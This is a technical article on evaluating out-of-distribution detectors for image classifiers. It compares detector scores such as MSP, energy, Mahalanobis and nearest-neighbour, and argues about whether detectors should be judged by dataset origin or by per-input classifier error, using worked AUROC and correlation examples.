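# Evaluating out-of-distribution detectors by how well their scores track per-input error

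## Classifiers, detector scores and kinds of shift

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives a score to each input to a trained classifier. A high score can warn that the input is unlike the classifier's training data or that the classifier's prediction is wrong. A detector can be good at identifying one of these problems and poor at identifying the other. Researchers mostly test the first ability, by checking how well the scores separate one collection of images from another. Testing the second requires comparing each input's score with whether the classifier got that input wrong.

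Both tests rest on the same machinery, which is easiest to see by following one photograph through an image classifier. Suppose the classifier sorts photographs into dog, cat and horse, and the photograph shows a dog. A neural network passes the pixels through many layers of arithmetic. The last layer but one produces a vector of numbers, often several hundred of them, called the features. The final layer takes a weighted sum of the features for each class, which yields one number per class, the logits. Say they come out as 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for horse. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

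$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, their sum is 64.7, and the probabilities are therefore 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, dog. Nothing in this procedure allows for the answer "none of these". A photograph of a bus also gets three probabilities that sum to one, and one of the three animals wins.

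The detector is meant to cover that gap. It computes a detector score $s(x)$ for the photograph $x$ from the logits or the features, and flags the photograph if $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$. A higher score means the photograph is more suspect. Many papers use confidence scores, where higher means less suspect, and negating a confidence score turns it into a detector score.

### Five scores

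The simplest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline. It is the probability of the top class, 0.844 for the dog photograph. As a detector score it becomes

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_i p_i = 0.156.$$

A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) suggests that no class clearly fits the input, because the classifier has spread its probability across several classes. But MSP is a poor estimate of the chance that a prediction is correct. For example, when Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class received an average probability of 91%. MSP can still work as a detector score if it tends to be lower on suspect inputs than on good ones.

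Predictive entropy uses the whole set of probabilities:

$$s_{\text{ent}}(x) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = 0.52.$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and with three classes it peaks at $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ when all three are equally likely. If the remaining 0.156 had all gone to cat, entropy would have dropped to 0.43 and MSP would not have changed. In practice the difference between entropy and MSP seems to be small. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, which for a fixed number of classes is a constant minus the entropy. They found that its detection results were highly correlated with those of MSP.

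The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, skips the softmax and works on the logits directly:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\ln \sum_i e^{z_i} = -\ln 64.7 = -4.17.$$

Subtracting 3 from each of the dog's logits gives 1, −1 and −2. This doesn't change the softmax probabilities, MSP or entropy, but it raises the energy to −1.17, because energy depends on the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards. Liu and colleagues give an example with real images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, gave an MSP of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 to a picture from SVHN, a set of photographed digits. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

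Liu and colleagues argue that the overall level of the logits can serve as a warning because ordinary training pushes energy down on the training data. The argument is loose, because the usual training loss depends only on differences between logits, so adding a constant to all of them changes the energy but not the loss. Experiments are therefore needed to support the claim that energy often separates datasets better than MSP.

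The remaining two scores use the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start from the worry that a softmax can be very confident about an input that lies far from the boundary between classes and equally far from any training data. Their remedy is to measure distance from the training data. They average the training features of each class $c$ to get a mean $\mu_c$, and compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that records how widely features scatter around their class means in each direction. The score for an input with features $h$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

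$$s_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales each direction by how much the features normally vary along it. If features vary with variance 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, a point two units from the mean along the first axis scores 1, while a point two units away along the second scores 16 because it is more unusual. Lee and colleagues' full method also slightly perturbs the input and combines scores from several layers, so not all published "Mahalanobis" results use this formula alone.

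*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) argues that a feature distance of this kind does not depend on the classifier's confidence in its prediction. Its evidence is that a version of the score without separate class distributions detects OOD inputs about as well as the original.

The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud in feature space. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test of that assumption on learned features, and the features failed it. Their alternative assumes no shape at all. They scale every feature vector to length one, store the vectors of the training images, and measure the distance from a new input's vector $\hat h$ to its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour $\hat h_{(k)}$:

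$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert \hat h - \hat h_{(k)} \rVert.$$

An input in a well-populated region has many training images close by and scores low. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to choose a threshold from familiar data alone, by computing the score for each item in a reference set and placing the threshold at the distance that only a chosen fraction of the items exceed. With 10,000 reference images and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 9,500th smallest distance.

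MSP, entropy and energy depend on the classifier's outputs, while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores depend on its features. A review by Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, makes the same division between logit-based and feature-based methods, and also lists reconstruction-based and generative methods.

### Kinds of shift

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data. A classifier can still get many ID inputs wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier for CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, misclassified 20.7% of the unshifted test images.

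In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) sort shifts from the training distribution by what happens to the label. Under *covariate shift*, the input looks different but still belongs to one of the known classes. A common example is a blurred photograph of a dog, which the classifier may or may not label correctly. *Sub-class shift* is a form of covariate shift in which the input belongs to a new variety of a known class, or the images were taken in a new setting. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears and is shown an ape of a breed absent from its training set. Under *new-class shift*, the true class is not among those the classifier can predict, so every prediction is an error.

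New-class inputs are near-OOD or far-OOD depending on how much they resemble the training data. For the ape-and-bear classifier, a meerkat is near-OOD because it is an unknown animal in a familiar sort of picture, while a house number is far-OOD. The first version of *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, makes a similar distinction. Its near-OOD datasets change only the classes, while its far-OOD datasets also change the visible style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD and SVHN is far-OOD.

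The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD is less clear for larger datasets. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) could not separate near from far by meaning, and instead grouped the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. On that benchmark, "near" roughly means "hard for current detectors", so the finding that detectors do worse on near-OOD inputs partly follows from the grouping.

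### AUROC, false-positive rates and the standard test

Comparing detectors calls for a measure that does not hang on one choice of threshold. The standard one is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of true alarms against the share of false alarms as the threshold moves, but the area has a simpler meaning. Take two groups of inputs, one that ought to score high and one that ought to score low, and draw one input at random from each. AUROC is the probability that the first gets the higher score, with ties counting half:

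$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(x^{+}) = s(x^{-})\big).$$

If the first group scores 0.5 and 0.9 and the second scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the first group's score is higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. A random score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that two scores have the same AUROC on every possible pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. For instance, a detector gets the same AUROC whether it reports a distance or the square of that distance.

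The definition of AUROC applies to any two groups of inputs. The OOD-detection AUROC measures how well a detector's score separates OOD inputs from ID inputs, and the error-detection AUROC measures how well it separates wrongly classified inputs from correctly classified ones.

A second common metric, the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR95), is measured at a single threshold and has two versions. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues treat ID inputs as the positives, so they set the threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and report the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so they set the threshold at which the detector flags 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags. Lower is better in both versions, but their values are not interchangeable. Some papers, including *Training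 Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017), report the true-negative rate, which is one minus FPR95 with ID inputs as the positives.

AUROC and FPR95 can rank detector scores differently because FPR95 measures performance at one threshold and AUROC measures it across the whole ranking. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on SVHN images, the energy score accepted 35.6% of them as in-distribution at the FPR95 threshold, compared with 48.5% for MSP. But MSP had the slightly higher AUROC, 91.9% against 91.0%.

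In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 version of the standard OOD test, the classifier trains on 50,000 images. The detector then scores 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images and all the images of one foreign dataset. Each image has an outlier label, 0 if it comes from CIFAR-10 and 1 if it comes from the foreign dataset. Comparing the scores with these labels gives one AUROC, and the procedure repeats for each foreign dataset. The classes must not overlap, so Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images that overlapped with CIFAR from Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD sets. The calculation does not take into account whether the classifier labelled each CIFAR-10 image correctly.

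Zhang and colleagues also run a "full-spectrum" variant that adds covariate-shifted images to the ID side, so flagging a blurred photo of a dog as OOD counts as a false alarm. All the detectors they tried performed much worse on this variant. The ID or OOD label still depends on the image's class, not on the classifier's prediction.

Sun and colleagues ran the standard test on one CIFAR-10 network, using four of the five scores and five out-of-distribution datasets. The table gives their results as percentages, with in-distribution inputs as the positive class.

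| Score | FPR95, SVHN | FPR95, Places365 (scenes) | Mean FPR95, five datasets | Mean AUROC, five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.7 | 62.5 | 57.7 | 90.9 |
| Energy | 54.4 | 42.8 | 38.0 | 93.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 9.2 | 83.5 | 37.9 | 86.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 28.0 | 47.8 | 29.2 | 94.6 |

The Mahalanobis score is far ahead of the others on the digits of SVHN but far behind them on the scenes of Places365, with the same network in both cases. An OOD-detection AUROC therefore describes a detector together with a pair of datasets, and the average over five datasets depends on the choice of datasets. Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods and likewise found that none was best across all datasets.

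### Two tasks for one score

In their 2016 paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to predict both whether a trained classifier will err on a particular test example and whether an example comes from a different distribution than the training data. They used the same score, MSP, for both problems and reported an AUROC for each.

On images, MSP detected errors and out-of-distribution inputs about equally well. For CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 93% for separating wrong from right predictions and 95% for separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 87% and 91%. The gaps were larger on text. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, MSP reached 89% on errors but 75% on posts from five newsgroups held out of training. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles, it reached 96% on errors but 61% at telling newspaper text from weblogs, which the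 authors describe as unusually close to the training data.

By contrast, in another experiment Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to recognise the sounds in short frames of speech, then mixed in background noise. The noise raised the average error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%, so MSP had trouble telling noisy speech from clean, with an AUROC of 68% for restaurant noise. An extra module, trained on artificially noised recordings to recognise abnormal input, reached 95%. The module is much the better detector by the standard OOD test, but there were few additional errors for it to warn about, and a user who discarded everything it flagged would have lost many predictions no worse than the rest. Hendrycks and Gimpel counted the result as a success because knowing that an input is unusual may matter even when it does not much confuse the network.

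Researchers came to study the two problems separately. In 2022 Jaeger and colleagues counted four research fields, each with its own metrics and baselines, in which researchers claimed to make classifiers safe to use by catching their failures. Studies of misclassification detection kept the error label and measured AUROC on wrong against right predictions, almost always on test data without any shift. Studies of OOD detection used the outlier label, and the only shift they tested was new classes. Studies of selective classification, which lets a classifier decline to answer, measured the error rate among the answers it gave. Studies of predictive uncertainty used scoring rules that combine ranking with calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Researchers in one field seldom used methods from another. Jaeger and colleagues name three technically similar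 confidence scores, one each from misclassification detection, selective classification and OOD detection, that nobody had compared before.

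## Should a flag mean "unfamiliar" or "wrong"?

The outlier label marks unfamiliar inputs and the error label marks wrong predictions, so together they sort inputs into four groups. The table gives an example of each group for the classifier of dogs, cats and horses.

| | Right prediction (error label 0) | Wrong prediction (error label 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** (outlier label 0) | An ordinary photograph of a dog, labelled "dog". The score should be low under both labels. | An ordinary photograph of a dog, labelled "cat". The score should be low under the outlier label and high under the error label. |
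| **Unfamiliar** (outlier label 1) | An overexposed photograph of a dog, labelled "dog". The score should be high under the outlier label and low under the error label. | A photograph of a bus, labelled "horse". The score should be high under both labels. |

The "unfamiliar" and "wrong" labels differ for the ordinary dog classified as "cat" and the overexposed dog classified as "dog". If two detectors swap ranks when a researcher replaces one label with the other on the same images, inputs of these two kinds must be the cause.

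For anyone who relies on the flag, errors on familiar inputs are more dangerous than errors on unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show an unaltered CIFAR-10 test photograph of a frog that their network misclassifies. The standard OOD test counts a low OOD score for this photograph as correct, but the wrong label then reaches whatever system uses the classifier.

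A detector that flags an unfamiliar input wastes a good prediction if the classifier labelled that input correctly. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that a classifier had labelled correctly with a probability near 100%. The label stayed correct, with a probability of 98%. The energy score ranked the photograph as safer than 99% of a set of images from new classes before the zoom, but only 83.7% afterwards. For ViM, a detector that combines features and logits, the figure fell to 61.6%. This is only one photograph, but it shows that a detector can respond to a change that leaves the prediction correct.

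When all the unfamiliar inputs come from new classes, no prediction on them can be right, so the two labels disagree only about familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If covariate-shifted images also count as unfamiliar, the labels disagree about the ones it gets right as well. Researchers have not agreed on whether to count them. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022), earlier work either left such images out of the test or treated them as OOD. Yang and colleagues objected that a classifier is supposed to generalise beyond its training data, so they counted the images as in-distribution. Zhang and colleagues did the same in their full-spectrum benchmark.

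### The argument for the error label

Guérin and colleagues think researchers should stop trying to settle that question and score detectors against errors. They define the scope of a classifier $f$ as the set of inputs it gets right,

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true label of $x$. Inputs outside this set are out-of-model-scope (OMS), and a perfect monitor flags exactly those. Another network trained on the same data will probably have a different scope and so need different flags. OMS detection in this sense is a way of testing detectors, and any existing OOD detector can take the test unchanged.

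Their argument starts from the purpose of a monitor, which is to stop wrong predictions before the rest of the system acts on them, in applications such as self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones choosing where to land. On this view, OOD detection is a stand-in for error detection, and it assumes that a network can handle all inputs that resemble its training data and no others.

They then argue that "in-distribution" has no sharp boundary. To show this they brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-34, a common image network, at each step:

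| Brightness factor | 1 (original) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.937 | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.379 |

At a factor of 2, the network has lost 13 points of accuracy but still gets four in five images right. The series has no clear step at which the images leave the distribution, so whoever builds the test has to pick one. Guérin and colleagues also cite a result that, in spaces with as many dimensions as images have, new data almost never fall between the training points. If in-distribution meant falling between those points, even ordinary test images would be outside the distribution, and only the training images would be safely inside it. One could instead call a set of images OOD when accuracy on it drops below a chosen level. That definition is clear once someone has set the level, but it applies to sets and can't be used to decide whether to flag a single image.

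The last premise is that a researcher can easily run the classifier on any labelled test set and compare its predictions with the true labels, so the evaluation doesn't need a stand-in for error.

Labeling inputs by whether the model's prediction is wrong avoids the dispute over where the distribution ends. Its weakest point is that people can still disagree about what a picture shows, which affects the error label as well as the out-of-distribution label. Guérin and colleagues give an example themselves when they ask whether the most heavily brightened photograph of a dog is still a dog. If nobody can say, nobody can say whether the prediction "dog" is wrong either.

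### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues tested how well unfamiliarity stands in for error. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in turn as the familiar data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three were copies of the test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three held adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly on purpose to make the network fail. Testing the 27 pairings on two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, gave 54 scenarios.

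They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the outlier labels themselves as its flags, and measured how well these flags picked out errors. Recall is the share of errors flagged, and precision is the share of flags that fall on errors. On new classes, precision was always 1 because every prediction there is wrong, but recall in the median scenario was below 0.93, so even a perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was even lower on the altered and adversarial images, and precision dropped too.

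The accuracies in the brightness series show where such losses come from. In this example, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are familiar and their copies at brightness factor 3 are unfamiliar. The network gets 630 of the originals and 4,480 of the bright copies wrong. A perfect OOD detector flags all 10,000 copies, so it catches 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, a recall of 0.88. It also flags 5,520 correct predictions, so its precision is 0.45.

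On new classes, recall depends on just two quantities, the classifier's error rate $e$ on familiar inputs and the share $\pi$ of inputs that come from new classes:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,e}.$$

If the classifier gets 6.3% of familiar images wrong and half the inputs come from new classes, a perfect OOD detector has a recall of 0.94 on errors. If only 1% of the inputs come from new classes, recall falls to 0.14, because most errors are then on familiar images, which the detector doesn't flag. The figure of 0.93 therefore reflects test sets with many OOD images.

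The second experiment compared six real monitors. Four were MSP, energy, and a version of each with ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values before computing the score. The other two were the Mahalanobis score and Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around each class's training features and flags an input whose features fall outside them. Guérin and colleagues used Wilcoxon signed-rank tests to check whether one monitor in each pair did consistently better across the 54 scenarios. They ran the tests once with outlier labels and once with error labels.

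Outside-the-Box had clearly the highest recall of errors, but its recall did not stand out on OOD inputs. ReAct's benefit was also clearest under the error label. A designer who chose a monitor from the OOD comparison could therefore have picked the wrong one for catching errors. Every monitor except Outside-the-Box needs a threshold, and each got the one that gave its best F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall. This limits the comparison, because a system in use has no labels for finding that threshold.

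The choice of label also affects how to build a monitor. Designers usually fit the monitor to all the training data, which they treat as examples of what is safe. But the ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these lay far from the rest of their class in a two-dimensional plot of the data. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training data, needs much larger boxes to include them. When Guérin and colleagues removed the misclassified training images before fitting a simple version of this monitor, its mean recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and its mean precision stayed at 0.68.

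The Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ for the gain in recall and also showed a slight but consistent loss of precision. The 54 scenarios share only six trained networks, so they are not independent trials and the p-value overstates the certainty. Still, the change takes almost no effort to make. Guérin and colleagues did not test the change on monitors that need a threshold.

### How the choice of label reorders detectors

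Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) found a much larger reversal on ImageNet in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*. They compared MSP with GradNorm, which computes its score from the gradients of a loss function, using the same ResNet-50 classifier and the same four new-class OOD datasets throughout. MSP's FPR95 was 27.54 points worse than GradNorm's when all ImageNet validation images counted as in-distribution, but 16.55 points better when only the correctly classified ones did.

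The reversal comes from the threshold, which here has to accept 95% of in-distribution images. Suppose the classifier gets 20 of every 100 in-distribution images wrong. The detector can reject only five of the 100, so it has to accept at least 15 of the 20 errors, even if it ranks all 20 as the most suspect. MSP tends to give errors low confidence, so the threshold has to drop far enough to accept most of them, and it then accepts many new-class images too. Removing the errors from the in-distribution group allows a stricter threshold. This helps a detector much less if it gives in-distribution errors the same scores as correct predictions.

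This comparison excludes errors on familiar inputs, so it doesn't test whether the detector catches them. To test that, Zhu and colleagues proposed the detection error rate, the share of all test inputs on which the detector either rejects a correct prediction or accepts a wrong one. They set the threshold using correctly classified training images and tested nine detectors on 45 classifiers and eight datasets, four with new classes and four with familiar ones. No detector consistently beat MSP by a significant margin.

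The detectors' ranking depends on the threshold, however. For VGG19, an older image network, MSP had the lowest average error rate (31.8%, against 33.7% for ReAct and 68.3% for ViM) when the threshold accepted 99% of the correctly classified training images. When it accepted 95%, ReAct was slightly ahead of MSP, with 21.2% against 21.8%.

*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) defines which inputs to accept by whether the deployed classifier labels them correctly. Inputs it gets wrong should be rejected, whether they are familiar, covariate-shifted or from a new class. The older conventions are special cases of this definition. Treating every covariate-shifted image as OOD is equivalent to assuming the classifier is always right on familiar images and always wrong on shifted ones, while treating them all as in-distribution is equivalent to assuming it is always right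 on both.

Real classifiers fall in between, at different points. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, a standard ResNet-50 got 36.2% right. A ResNet-50 from CLIP, a family of models pretrained on images paired with text, got 60.6%. Rejecting all of these images would discard correct predictions by the CLIP model on about three in five of them, while accepting them all would let through errors on the other two.

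Averly and Chao measured detectors separately on errors on familiar images, covariate-shifted images and new classes. MSP accepted the fewest errors on familiar images with every classifier they tried, and it generally best separated right from wrong predictions on shifted images. No detector was consistently best on new classes. They found that the hard part was distinguishing shifted images that the classifier got right from familiar images that it got wrong, the two disputed cells of the table. In a comparison on ImageNet-R, MSP separated these groups much better than energy did.

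Yang and colleagues traced a reversal of this kind to particular images. Their dataset, ImageNet-OOD, contains 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet's usual thousand. They took the images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes those thousand classes, so that the pictures would look like ImageNet's, and they hand-picked classes that can be distinguished from the thousand. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, averaged over 13 networks, for ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD images together. Max-logit is the network's largest output before the softmax.

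| Score | OOD-detection AUROC | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Max-logit | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3 | 55.0 |

Max-logit leads MSP by 0.7 points under the outlier label but trails it by 2.8 under the error label. New-class images count as positives under both labels, and Yang and colleagues found that the two scores ranked these images almost identically. The scores differed on the ImageNet images that the classifier got wrong, which max-logit ranked as safer than MSP did. Max-logit's small lead in OOD detection came from assigning higher confidence to these wrong predictions.

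All these rankings are from 2022 and 2023, so they can't show how later detectors would do. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a detector paper from April 2026, still follows the criticised practice of scoring images by their dataset of origin. One of its tests counts covariate-shifted versions of ImageNet, including ImageNet-A, as in-distribution. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that fooled earlier classifiers, and Averly and Chao's standard ResNet-50 got none of them right. With such a classifier, a detector would earn credit on this test for accepting ImageNet-A images, even though every prediction on them is wrong.

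### Unfamiliarity as a warning of error

Another option is to keep OOD detectors as they are and change what people use them for. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers*, a 2025 position paper, contends that tests on new classes understate how useful these detectors are. It argues that they would be better used to catch subtle changes in the input, such as a change in image quality, that leave the true label alone but reduce the network's accuracy. It reasons that an OOD detector measures how much support an input has in the training data, and that a network can't be relied on to predict correctly without such support. In a case study on outlining polyps in medical images, the paper estimates that using detectors this way cuts the expected cost per patient by more than 40%.

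Under this argument, support is necessary for reliable prediction but need not be sufficient. An input that lacks support is therefore suspect, but one with plenty of support can still get a wrong label, so a detector that worked exactly as described would still miss the misclassified frog.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which Guérin co-wrote, gives figures for both sides. Dario and colleagues trained a small network to find the runway in images of an aircraft's approach, and counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or reported a false one. One monitor flagged images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges was extreme compared with the training set. Another flagged unusual values inside the network. Dario and colleagues use the term OMS only for this second kind of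 monitor, although Guérin and colleagues had used it for a way of testing any monitor.

The network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 uncorrupted test images. The image-property monitor flagged 19.1% of the images, and the network was wrong on about 21% of those, so the monitor did hardly better than flagging images at random. The monitor inside the network flagged 10.6% of the images, and the network was wrong on about 38% of those.

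The order reversed under the strongest Gaussian noise, where the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The image-property monitor caught all of these errors because it flagged every image, while the monitor inside the network caught errors on only 4.7% of the images. But the image-property monitor also flagged 99.8% of the images under the mildest noise, when the network was still right on 68.1% of them. Its flags separated noisy images from clean ones, and noisy images do produce more errors, but the flags were almost no help in predicting which noisy images the network would get wrong.

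Dario and colleagues accept such losses for the sake of caution, arguing that these corruptions are rare in practice. They conclude that the two kinds of monitor complement each other. This conclusion is compatible with judging monitors by the error label, and the team in fact scored both kinds by the errors they caught and the correct predictions they discarded.

### Objections to the error label

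An outlier label stays the same when the classifier changes, so the makers of a benchmark can publish it once with the images. Error labels change with every model, so two research groups that test the same detector on different networks use different labels, and a team that retrains its classifier has to test its detector again. Recomputing the labels only takes another run over the test set, and Averly and Chao's figures for ImageNet-R show why the labels should change with the model.

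The loss of comparability is a stronger objection. Averly and Chao left ReAct out of their study because its settings can change the classifier's accuracy, and therefore the labels they used to score detectors. A detector could also look good because its classifier makes errors that are easy to spot. To address this, Jaeger and colleagues' FD-Shifts benchmark scores the classifier and detector together.

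Another worry is that a right answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. At brightness factor 4, the ResNet-34 classifies 37.9% of the images correctly. A cautious engineer might want a flag on every image at this brightness, but the error label counts flags on correctly classified images as false alarms.

Over the full test set, though, flagging this whole group still raises a detector's error-detection score, because most of the predictions in the group are wrong. Suppose the test set holds equal numbers of original images and copies at factor 4, and the detector gives one low score to all the originals and one high score to all the copies. Its OOD-detection AUROC is 1, and its error-detection AUROC, calculated from the two accuracies with ties counting half, is 0.81. Part of the remaining 0.19 may be unattainable for any detector, if nothing about the bright images indicates which predictions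 will be correct. An error-detection AUROC below 1 is therefore not always a fault in the detector, and it makes more sense to compare detectors on the same images than to compare each one with a perfect score.

If a wrong answer would be disastrous, the engineer can still choose to reject all the bright images. The error label helps with that decision by showing that the added safety would mean giving up 37.9% of the good predictions.

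True labels aren't available in deployment. Dario and colleagues call the model's scope "purely theoretical" because knowing it would require the true label of every possible input. The outlier label has the same problem, since inputs don't arrive marked with their dataset of origin. Both labels are for testing a detector before deployment, and the detector uses neither when it runs.

The remaining objection is that the test set may not resemble the inputs the system later receives. A detector that catches errors on blurred images may miss them on images taken in fog. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) use the output of OOD detectors to estimate a deployed network's accuracy without labels, and their estimates are typically off by 0.01 to 0.1. Such an estimate can warn an operator that accuracy has fallen, but it doesn't identify which predictions are wrong.

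The case for the error label is weakest when finding new classes is a goal in itself. Yang and colleagues point to systems that collect examples of unknown categories to learn them later. Someone sorting wildlife photographs to find unknown species has no use for a flag on a badly lit fox that the classifier mistook for a dog. Guérin and colleagues' first premise, that the monitor exists to stop wrong predictions, is false for this user, so the outlier label is the right one. But the premise holds for much of the research it was aimed at, since Yang and colleagues note that earlier papers often justified new-class detection as a way to prevent failures.

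MSP's good results on errors don't make it good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In a position paper, *Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier trained only on known classes can't be expected to recognise what lies outside them. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs that is shown an aeroplane may label it with high confidence if it has some feature that separates cats from dogs, even though it looks like neither animal. They see no simple fix, because the classifier has learned only which of its classes fits an input best, not whether any of them fits.

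## Measuring how a score tracks error input by input

Testing a detector against the error label gives each input two numbers, the detector's score and a label that is 1 if the classifier's prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose ten inputs have scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the classifier gets three of them wrong, those scored 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40. The detector has some ability to identify errors, because two of its three highest scores fall on them. But it also gave 0.90 to a correct prediction and only 0.40 to an error. Several statistics can express how well the scores track error as a single number, and on these ten inputs they range from 0.40 to 0.76.

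### Correlation and AUROC on ten inputs

Pearson's correlation, $r$, measures how closely two columns of numbers follow a straight line. When one column contains only zeros and ones, statisticians call it the point-biserial correlation. McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, give a formula for this case:

$$r = \frac{\bar s_1 - \bar s_0}{\sigma_s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here $\bar s_1$ and $\bar s_0$ are the mean scores of wrong and right predictions, respectively, $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of all scores, and $p$ is the error rate. The ten inputs have means of 0.717 and 0.471, a standard deviation of 0.280 and an error rate of 0.3, so $r$ is 0.40. Its square, 0.16, is the share of the variance in the error label that a linear function of the score can account for.

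The error-detection AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one error and one correct prediction, in which the error has the higher score. Three errors and seven correct predictions make 21 pairs. The error at 0.95 scores higher than all seven correct predictions, the one at 0.80 higher than six, and the one at 0.40 higher than three, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76.

The rank-biserial correlation uses the same pairs but runs from −1 to 1 like other correlations. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, here (16 − 5)/21 = 0.52. If $f$, $u$ and $t$ are the shares of pairs in the right order, in the wrong order and tied, then AUROC is $f + t/2$. Since the shares add up to one,

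$$2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1 = 2f + t - (f + u + t) = f - u.$$

The rank-biserial correlation and the AUROC therefore carry the same information, with or without ties. *Bayesian Rank-Based Hypothesis Testing for the Rank Sum Test* (2017) gives a small example from film ratings. Of nine pairs, three go one way, five go the other and one is tied, so the rank-biserial correlation is −2/9, or −0.22. The corresponding AUROC is 3.5/9, or 0.39.

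Spearman's correlation is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks, with tied values given the average of the places they occupy. The ten scores get ranks 1 to 10, from lowest to highest. In the error column, the seven zeros occupy places 1 to 7, so each gets rank 4, and the three ones occupy places 8 to 10, so each gets rank 9. The resulting correlation is 0.42, which is lower than the rank-biserial 0.52 even though both depend only on the order of the scores.

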